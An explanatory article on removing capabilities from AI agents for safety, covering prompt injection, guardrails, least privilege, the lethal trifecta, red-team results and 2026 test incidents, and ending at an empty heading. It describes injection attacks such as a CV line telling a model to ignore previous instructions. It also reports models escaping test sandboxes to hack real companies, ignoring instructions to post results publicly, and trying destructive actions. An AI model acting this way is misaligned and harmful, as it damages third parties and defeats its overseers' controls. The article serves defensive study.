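# Leaving capabilities out of AI agents as a safety measure

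## What does it mean to leave a capability out of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent files receipts from a business trip. It reads a photo of each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, enters the expense in the employer's system, and looks at the result. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent changes its plan. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells several agents that run on them.

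Leaving a capability out of an AI agent means deliberately not providing one that the agent could have had. For example, a developer can keep the agent offline, start each session without memories of earlier ones, or let it read email but not send it. A limitation that exists only because the model is too weak does not count, because nobody chose it.

Safety is one reason developers give for leaving out a capability. An agent cannot misuse a capability it does not have, whether by mistake or under an attacker's influence. But leaving it out also makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot help a user who wants an email sent.

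### The four layers of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers. The model is the trained system that reads, reasons and decides on the next step. The harness contains the instructions and limits the model works under, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems it can reach. Engineers often use "harness" more broadly, for all the software that gives a model instructions, tools and a loop in which to act. The broader sense is more useful for understanding omitted capabilities, because functions such as memory are usually part of that software. An agent framework is a harness that other people can reuse to build their own agents.

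A developer can leave a capability out at any of these layers. At the model layer, they can keep a subject out of the training data or withhold the whole model. At the harness layer, they can leave out memory. OpenAI did this in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent launched in October 2025. The agent could not read or write ChatGPT's stored memories, according to OpenAI's help page, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time.

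Omissions in the tools layer are the easiest to picture, since the developer just doesn't attach the tool. Developers now attach many tools through connectors, which let an agent read or act in another service, and through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools and data sources. Adding another tool takes little effort, so leaving one out has become more of a deliberate choice.

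The usual method at the environment layer is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a desktop computer. Code the agent runs can access the folder the user selected and little else on the machine, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox. Developers can also use isolation before release, as OpenAI has done by training offline.

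Leaving out a capability at one layer can fail because of what remains at another. If a developer removes an agent's tool for fetching web pages but leaves a tool that runs any command on a computer with a network connection, the agent can still fetch web pages by running a command. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools for this reason in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. If an agent only needs to save its output to a file, OWASP recommends a tool that can only write files.

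### Prompt injection and the attack surface

Some of the harm that omissions are meant to prevent comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading a request and deleting the wrong files. Much of the rest comes from outsiders, who mainly attack agents through prompt injection. They place text in material that an agent will read, to make the agent follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

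The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands and data apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. Training can make a language model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than any in the CV, but it does not strictly separate the two, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

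Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points at which an outsider can influence a system or get something out of it. For an agent, these include every web page it reads, every tool it calls and every note it keeps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that each component widens the attack surface. Web search lets strangers put text in front of the model. Broader access to computers lets an attacker who has taken control of the agent do more, such as run malicious scripts or send unauthorised email. Removing search therefore gives attackers one fewer way to influence the agent. Removing email doesn't make the agent any harder to fool, but it limits the damage an attacker can do after taking control.

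### Omissions and guardrails

Leaving a capability out of an AI agent removes the means to act, unlike a guardrail, which leaves the means in place and is meant to control their use. Guardrails include written instructions, training that teaches a model to refuse, classifiers (usually smaller models that watch for bad requests or actions), and rules that make an agent stop and ask.

OWASP has a worked example that shows the difference. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming mail. The developer picked a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests three remedies:

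- use a tool that contains only mail-reading functions;
- log in to the mail service with a permission that covers reading only, so that the service itself rejects any attempt to send;
- have the user review each draft and press "send".

With either of the first two remedies, the assistant cannot forward anything, even if the hidden instructions fool it completely. The review step still allows sending and relies on the user to notice that something is wrong. OWASP also mentions limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, which would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

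Products usually combine omissions and guardrails. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* lists both as safety measures: the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications, and it pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching. Being unable to download files is an omission, while the pause is a guardrail because the agent can still act on the bank's site.

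Anthropic's engineers make a similar distinction between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. They count training, instructions and classifiers as supervision, because these shape only what a model tends to do. Some evidence suggests that these tendencies don't reliably stop an agent from using a more powerful tool than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. It reports that six of the agents, without being attacked, chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

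It is not always clear whether a capability has been left out. A sandbox that blocks network access leaves out that capability only while the block holds, and the block is software that can have flaws. An allowlist, which permits listed sites or actions and refuses all others, omits some capabilities and grants others. Anthropic's engineers say they used to think of an allowlist of websites as a filter on destinations and now think of it as a grant of capability, because an agent that can reach a site can use every function the site offers. If a listed site accepts uploads, the agent can use it to send data out, even if the developer added it for another purpose.

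### Degrees of omission

Omissions also differ in how much has to happen before the agent can use the capability. There are roughly five degrees, from strongest to weakest.

The strongest way to leave out a capability is never to build it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox can let a particular command run unsandboxed, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user might get a dangerous command through. The first version of Claude Cowork had no component with the authority to grant such an exception, so an attacker could not obtain one through persuasion.

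A developer can also build a capability but not release it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, though it expects models of similar ability to become suitable for broader release as defenders secure important systems. The company can reverse its decision to withhold the model without writing new code.

A developer can also release a capability to selected users. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes a setting that lets a company's administrators choose which connectors their staff can use. The same agent may therefore be able to read shared files at one company but not at another.

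A default-off capability is present in the product but inactive until a user or administrator turns it on. For example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access unless someone allows it. The protection depends on how many people change the setting and how carefully they do so.

The weakest way to leave out a capability is to require approval each time the agent uses it. Claude Code can read files in its working folder freely, but in its original design it had to ask before changing anything. This is barely an omission, because the agent still has the capability and only needs a person's permission to use it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. This suggests that an agent restricted in this way soon works much like an unrestricted one, though the approval rate alone does not show that people let dangerous actions through,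 since most requests were presumably harmless. When Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of requests fell by 84% because the firmer limit on what the agent could reach made many of them unnecessary.

A capability can move from one degree to another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations start an agent with narrow access and widen it as they come to understand its behaviour. This widening can happen quickly. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch, and moved its users to products that support downloads.

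### Least privilege and economy of mechanism

The idea of protecting a system by giving its parts less power is much older than AI agents. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Most of the case for leaving capabilities out of agents rests on two of them.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. It mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because only a few programs could have been responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of what happens without it. A company lets an agent install software patches and, for simplicity, gives it permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a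 patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If it had been able to write only to the software it was updating, it could not have deleted them.

Economy of mechanism is the rule that a design should be as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to security because normal use does not reveal flaws that open unwanted paths, since normal users do not try improper paths. Finding these flaws requires inspecting the system line by line, which is practical only if the system is small.

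The two principles often lead to the same design, but not always. A framework whose only tool runs arbitrary commands has very little mechanism but a great deal of privilege. Replacing that tool with ten narrow ones would reduce the privilege but add code to inspect. Anyone who calls a small agent safe should therefore specify whether "small" means little mechanism or little privilege.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A payroll program does one job, so an administrator can list what it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that a language model "represents all possible programs at once", and which one it will behave as depends on the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers are tempted to hand over a wide range of tools and passwords at the start because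 agents are valuable for their flexibility. That paper breaks the problem into several decisions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, what object or amount the tool may act on, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent.

One approach is to set permissions for each task. Companies normally give employees permissions by role, because reissuing access for every piece of work would be impractical. But an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. If the system never issues a credential, the agent cannot misuse it, however capable the agent is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a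 similar standard, limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task and adjusting them as the task changes. However, the system has to judge what each task needs, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. The agent could still misuse any credential the system issues by mistake.

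Regulators and practitioners have taken up the same principle. IMDA, the Singapore government agency for information and media, suggests that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems when they plan it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications. OWASP uses the term for giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs.

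### Why the motive matters

Two agents can lack the same capability for different reasons. One developer might leave out long-term memory because an attacker could plant instructions in it. Another might leave it out to keep the code simple, save on storage, or avoid the legal duties that come with holding personal data. Pi, an agent framework, is small because its developer wanted simplicity. These omissions look alike from the outside, and on a given day they may give a user the same protection.

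Even when a developer leaves out a capability for security reasons, those reasons may have little to do with protecting the user. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the files on the user's computer. Anthropic says this design protects its infrastructure, and its customers from one another. The user's files are also out of reach, but mostly because the code runs on a different computer.

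The reason for leaving a capability out helps predict how long it will stay out. If a developer omits it to save money, it will probably return when it gets cheaper, whether or not it has become safer. If the reason is safety, the developer should want better defences first. Other pressures can also loosen a safety measure. Anthropic moved the part of Claude Cowork that directs the agent out of its sandbox because any failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable. The code the agent runs stayed in the sandbox, and Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal.

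The reason for an omission matters even more when judging whether omission works as a safety strategy. That strategy requires developers to give up something useful because it is dangerous. If a company dropped a feature because few customers wanted it, that doesn't show whether the company would drop one that many wanted. Counting every missing feature as a safety decision would make restraint look more common, and easier, than it is.

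Companies' motives for leaving out capabilities are hard to establish, since the evidence is mostly what they say about themselves. Atlas is one of the better documented cases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* presented the agent's limits as safeguards against risks that come with access to a user's browsing history and logged-in sites, and Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee at the launch warning of "an entirely new set of risks". These statements are good evidence that safety was one reason for the limits, but they don't rule out others. A browser agent that cannot run code or download files is also easier to build and ship.

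## Why remove a capability instead of guarding it?

The security argument for leaving out a capability is that attacks that depend on it fail even when they fool the model completely. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in the material it reads. Defences that stop most attacks still let some through, and an attacker can keep trying.

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads, has no known fix. A developer can tell the model to ignore such instructions, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that there are endless ways to phrase them. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

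### Why stopping most attacks is not enough

If a defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 460. An attacker can easily make that many attempts by sending variations of one email to thousands of people. For this reason, Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security.

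The formula overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably the attack fails in some scenarios however often it is tried. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so a model's resistance depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

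Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants had not run out of working attacks by the end. They had two advantages that real attackers usually lack: they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, though only for attacks that get a single turn.

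Published defences for AI models have done badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and using hidden signals to detect tampering. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers got past every defence they faced.

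Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in some tests, detailed knowledge of the defence. Their results show that such an attacker can break the defences, but don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Better defences in 2026

Models have since become much harder to hijack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test and train its models, and reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injections better than earlier OpenAI models in every evaluation. OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol's defense against attacks hidden in material it reads was 97.13% (Cross, 2026). According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. In a more general test by the security firm Gray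 Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The strongest challenge to the case for omission is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack it with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

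However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model. An attacker who tunes them on the current one might do better, which was the main lesson of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Even if no attack succeeds in 72 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence and assuming the scenarios are independent. Repeating each scenario ten times adds less information than testing new ones would.

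A working attack appeared within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode with Opus 5. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five runs in one set and four of five in another. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate, but they show that it is not zero.

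Training agents against more known attacks won't necessarily make them more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. AI companies also still pay people to look for weaknesses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, several leading companies are sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for injections against agents in commercial use.

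The 2026 results weaken the claim that guardrails fail often, at least for the best models. But guardrails still have a small chance of failing, and removing the capability eliminates that risk. Whether this is worth losing the capability depends on how much damage a single failure would do.

### Which combinations are dangerous

An agent with no capabilities is useless, so a developer has to choose which ones to remove. Two rules of thumb from 2025 are based on which capabilities are dangerous in combination, rather than which are dangerous alone.

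Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. Users can easily combine all three by accident, because MCP lets them mix tools from different sources and no single vendor controls the result. A single connector can also supply all three. Willison describes one for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that could read strangers' public comments, read private code, and publish changes where strangers could see them.

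Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should work only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check.

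Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack through a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input. Running it in a test environment with no real data removes its access to private information. To restrict what it can send, the developer could allow it to write only to trusted recipients, or have the user check each draft. These choices produce very different products. For example, an assistant that reads only mail from close friends is safer, but it can't help with most of an inbox.

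The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can change a company's servers, but cannot send data out. This agent does not have the full trifecta, but the Rule of Two still requires supervision because a web page could make the agent damage the servers. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this broader coverage because the trifecta covers only data theft.

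Willison later updated *New prompt injection papers* to object that Meta had marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe in its diagram, when that pair can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that can read strangers' comments and post to a public forum could post abuse if a comment contained instructions to do so. Meta's article does say that satisfying the rule is not enough and that developers also need protections such as least privilege.

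The Rule of Two is also looser in that Meta allows all three properties under supervision, whereas Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. Human supervision can be weak. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But their refusal rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

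Meta applies its rule to each session, so an agent can give up one property before gaining another. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't regain that ability later in the session, because text from the web is still in its context. Starting a new session clears that text, unless the agent's memory carries an attacker's instructions forward.

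### Counting the ways data can leak

Designers can also use the trifecta to compare omissions by counting leak paths. An agent might have four private data sources (a mailbox, a calendar, a file store and a customer database), three untrusted inputs (incoming email, web pages and shared documents) and two outbound channels (sending email and making web requests). A leak needs one of each, so this agent has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible leak paths.

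| Change to the agent | Calculation | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 |
| Drop one data source | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Drop one untrusted input | 4 × 2 × 2 | 16 |
| Drop one outbound channel | 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 |
| Drop both outbound channels | 4 × 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Add a chat connector that does all three | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |

Removing one item from the shortest list eliminates the largest share of the paths, and emptying any list eliminates them all. Outbound channels are often a good place to start. Willison considers them by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out.

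Adding the chat connector increases the agent's paths from 24 to 60. The connector holds private messages, receives messages from outsiders and can post replies, so it lengthens all three lists.

Going from 24 paths to 12 doesn't necessarily halve the chance of a leak, because the customer database may matter more than the other three sources combined, and an attacker needs only one working path. The count is also accurate only if the developer knows every channel. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and the message could contain images that loaded from an outside website when the user opened it. Those image requests could carry data to an attacker, even though the email itself went only to the user.

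### Designs that limit what an agent can do after reading

Removing a whole class of tools is a blunt approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns for removing a capability only when it is dangerous. They follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

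| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer did not foresee, and any reaction to results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Changing the plan in light of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; a later step combines the answers | Tasks that do not split into separate pieces |
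| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Planning that depends on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the data | Improvising while the task runs |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that reflect the details of the request |

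Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant decides at the start to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email, because the assistant writes the body after reading the calendar.

The dual-LLM pattern separates the work further. A model without tools might find an email address in an untrusted document and store it under a label. The planning model can then request a message to that label without seeing the address, which ordinary software fills in when it sends the message. This prevents instructions in the document from reaching the planning model, but the address may still be wrong or malicious.

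Removing capabilities limits some agents much more than others in the paper's ten case studies. An email assistant loses little by planning its actions in advance, because a stranger's message should rarely decide what it does. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a model that can't see a query's results can't judge whether they answer the question. A recruiting agent could have a model read each CV separately and return only a fixed set of details, such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate could still inflate their own entry but couldn't lower anyone else's.

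Removing capabilities limits coding agents the most. The safest design in the paper lets the agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent gets no explanations or examples, which are much of why programmers read documentation. The case studies contain arguments about these losses but no measurements.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that agents built for a specific application can be secured, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defences rely on current language models. A general-purpose agent needs powerful tools and must adapt to whatever it reads, and the design patterns they propose work by restricting both. The low attack success rates of 2026 make it more plausible that some users will accept an agent without guarantees,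 but they don't refute the conclusion that guarantees are unlikely.

### Harm without a leak or an attacker

An attack can do harm without sending any data out. In one scenario from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Removing every outbound channel would not help this user. If the assistant couldn't change the mailbox, the message would stay marked as unread, but the summary could still omit it. Almost any agent that reads untrusted text can give its user a misleading answer, and removing capabilities does little to prevent that.

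Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, which would have destroyed training work in progress. Auto mode blocked both attempts. The trifecta and the Rule of Two are not designed for such cases, and Meta explicitly says its rule does not cover agent mistakes.

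Leaving out a capability protects well against mistakes because it works whatever their cause. A guardrail has to detect a dangerous action to block it, and mistakes can be hard to detect. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of Anthropic's auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed significantly more of the actions it should have blocked than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check edits to files.

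### Users who get around restrictions

If a careful developer leaves out a capability that users want, they may choose a less careful product or switch the protection off, and the restriction then no longer protects them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Willison reports that OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that connects to the user's messaging apps, had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub two months after it appeared, and he lists it among systems with the lethal trifecta. He has also described getting "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, while worrying about the risks.

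These figures only partly support the objection. People who skip permission checks are avoiding constant interruptions, and a missing capability doesn't interrupt anyone. GitHub stars show interest in OpenClaw, but they don't show that its users came from a safer agent. Still, people have a good reason to switch away from an agent that can't do their main task, so leaving out a capability protects more people when they rarely need it.

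Anthropic addresses the same problem with a better guardrail. It says that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others. This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because more active programmers may have been more likely to adopt it.

### Limits enforced outside the agent

A developer can also keep a capability and remove only its dangerous uses. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker argues for strict controls in ordinary software outside the agent. People want agents because they solve problems flexibly, but that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by shaping how a model thinks. Brooker would run the agent in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway that checks every tool call against fixed rules.

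Brooker gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds through a gateway. The gateway allows only one refund per order and rejects any refund larger than the original price. Even if an attacker fools the agent completely, the company can't refund more than the customer paid for an order. A clever message may change a classifier's judgement of whether a refund looks suspicious, but it can't affect the gateway's rules, which only compare numbers.

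Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the gateway described in the post, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. Enforcing access rules outside the program they restrict is an old security practice, and the argument applies it to agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

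Exact limits can still permit a lot of harm. Brooker's two rules don't show whether a customer deserves a refund, so a hijacked agent could refund every order in full. The company would need another rule, such as a cap on the daily total. Limits suit refunds because software can measure the harm in money. A coding agent that installs outside software is harder to limit, because no number separates a safe package from a malicious one. The company can restrict the agent to an approved list, but someone has to maintain the list and check each new package before the agent can use it.

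## What happens when agents are cut off from the internet?

Programmers often download other people's software and read documentation online, so a coding agent without internet access lacks much of what they rely on. But an agent with internet access reads text from strangers and can send data out. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, without internet access, then let users turn that access on less than three weeks later. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic removed live internet access from models they were still training or testing, after models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

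### Codex and its internet setting

OpenAI launched Codex inside ChatGPT on 16 May 2025. Each task ran on OpenAI's servers in a separate container that held a copy of the user's code. A setup script could first go online to download the software the project needed. The agent then worked offline and could use only what was already in the container. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but it may have had other reasons too, since Codex was an early preview and an isolated container is easier to run.

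On 3 June 2025, OpenAI began letting subscribers to some paid plans give Codex internet access for particular projects. Access stayed off by default, and users who turned it on could limit the agent to an allowlist of sites and to requests that fetch pages rather than submit data. OpenAI warned in its documentation that an online agent could follow instructions planted in a web page, leak code or passwords, or bring in malicious software. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the user's latest work to a stranger's server.

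Codex tasks on OpenAI's servers still ran offline by default in early 2026. By then, web search in the version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer returned pages from a copy of the web that OpenAI keeps, unless the user chose live results. Some ChatGPT workspaces have a similar setting called offline web search. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, ChatGPT cannot use this setting to retrieve a page that OpenAI has not stored. Searching stored pages removes one way of leaking data, because the agent sends no request to an outsider's site, but it still allows prompt injection, because a stored page can contain the same hidden instructions as the original.

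A Codex user who turns on internet access mostly puts their own code and passwords at risk, but a company that gives an unreleased model internet access may put people at risk who have no connection to the company.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

Before releasing their models, AI companies test how well they can hack. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from hacking, to measure what the model is able to do. In July 2026, several models attacked real systems during testing.

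OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described another as "even more capable", according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking, and that Hugging Face had counted "tens of thousands of automated actions". In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the attack had also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

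A day before that disclosure, OpenAI described a milder case. It had told a model to share its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat. The model instead posted them on a public site, in line with the benchmark's instructions, although its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. OpenAI noted that earlier models would stop when they met such a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

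OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from a test in January 2026. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

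Two of these incidents caused clear damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In a third incident, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

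Such incidents were rare. Anthropic found the first three, which involved six test runs, by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs actually had internet access, so the rate among the ones that did may be higher. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. The low rate is only limited reassurance, because companies run these tests many thousands of times and a single run can harm strangers.

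OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its own models had reached the internet through a similar mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had instead left internet access on because it wanted agents to find and download their own tools, as a human attacker would. The agents were allowed to attack only a set of simulated networks. In the three days after the test began on 25 July, they took 19 actions that the institute considered outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, which included registering accounts with outside internet services. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute reported on 4 August.

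The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It says one possible cause is that it had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. Still, agents without a connection could not have opened the accounts, however vague their instructions were.

### The two October cut-offs

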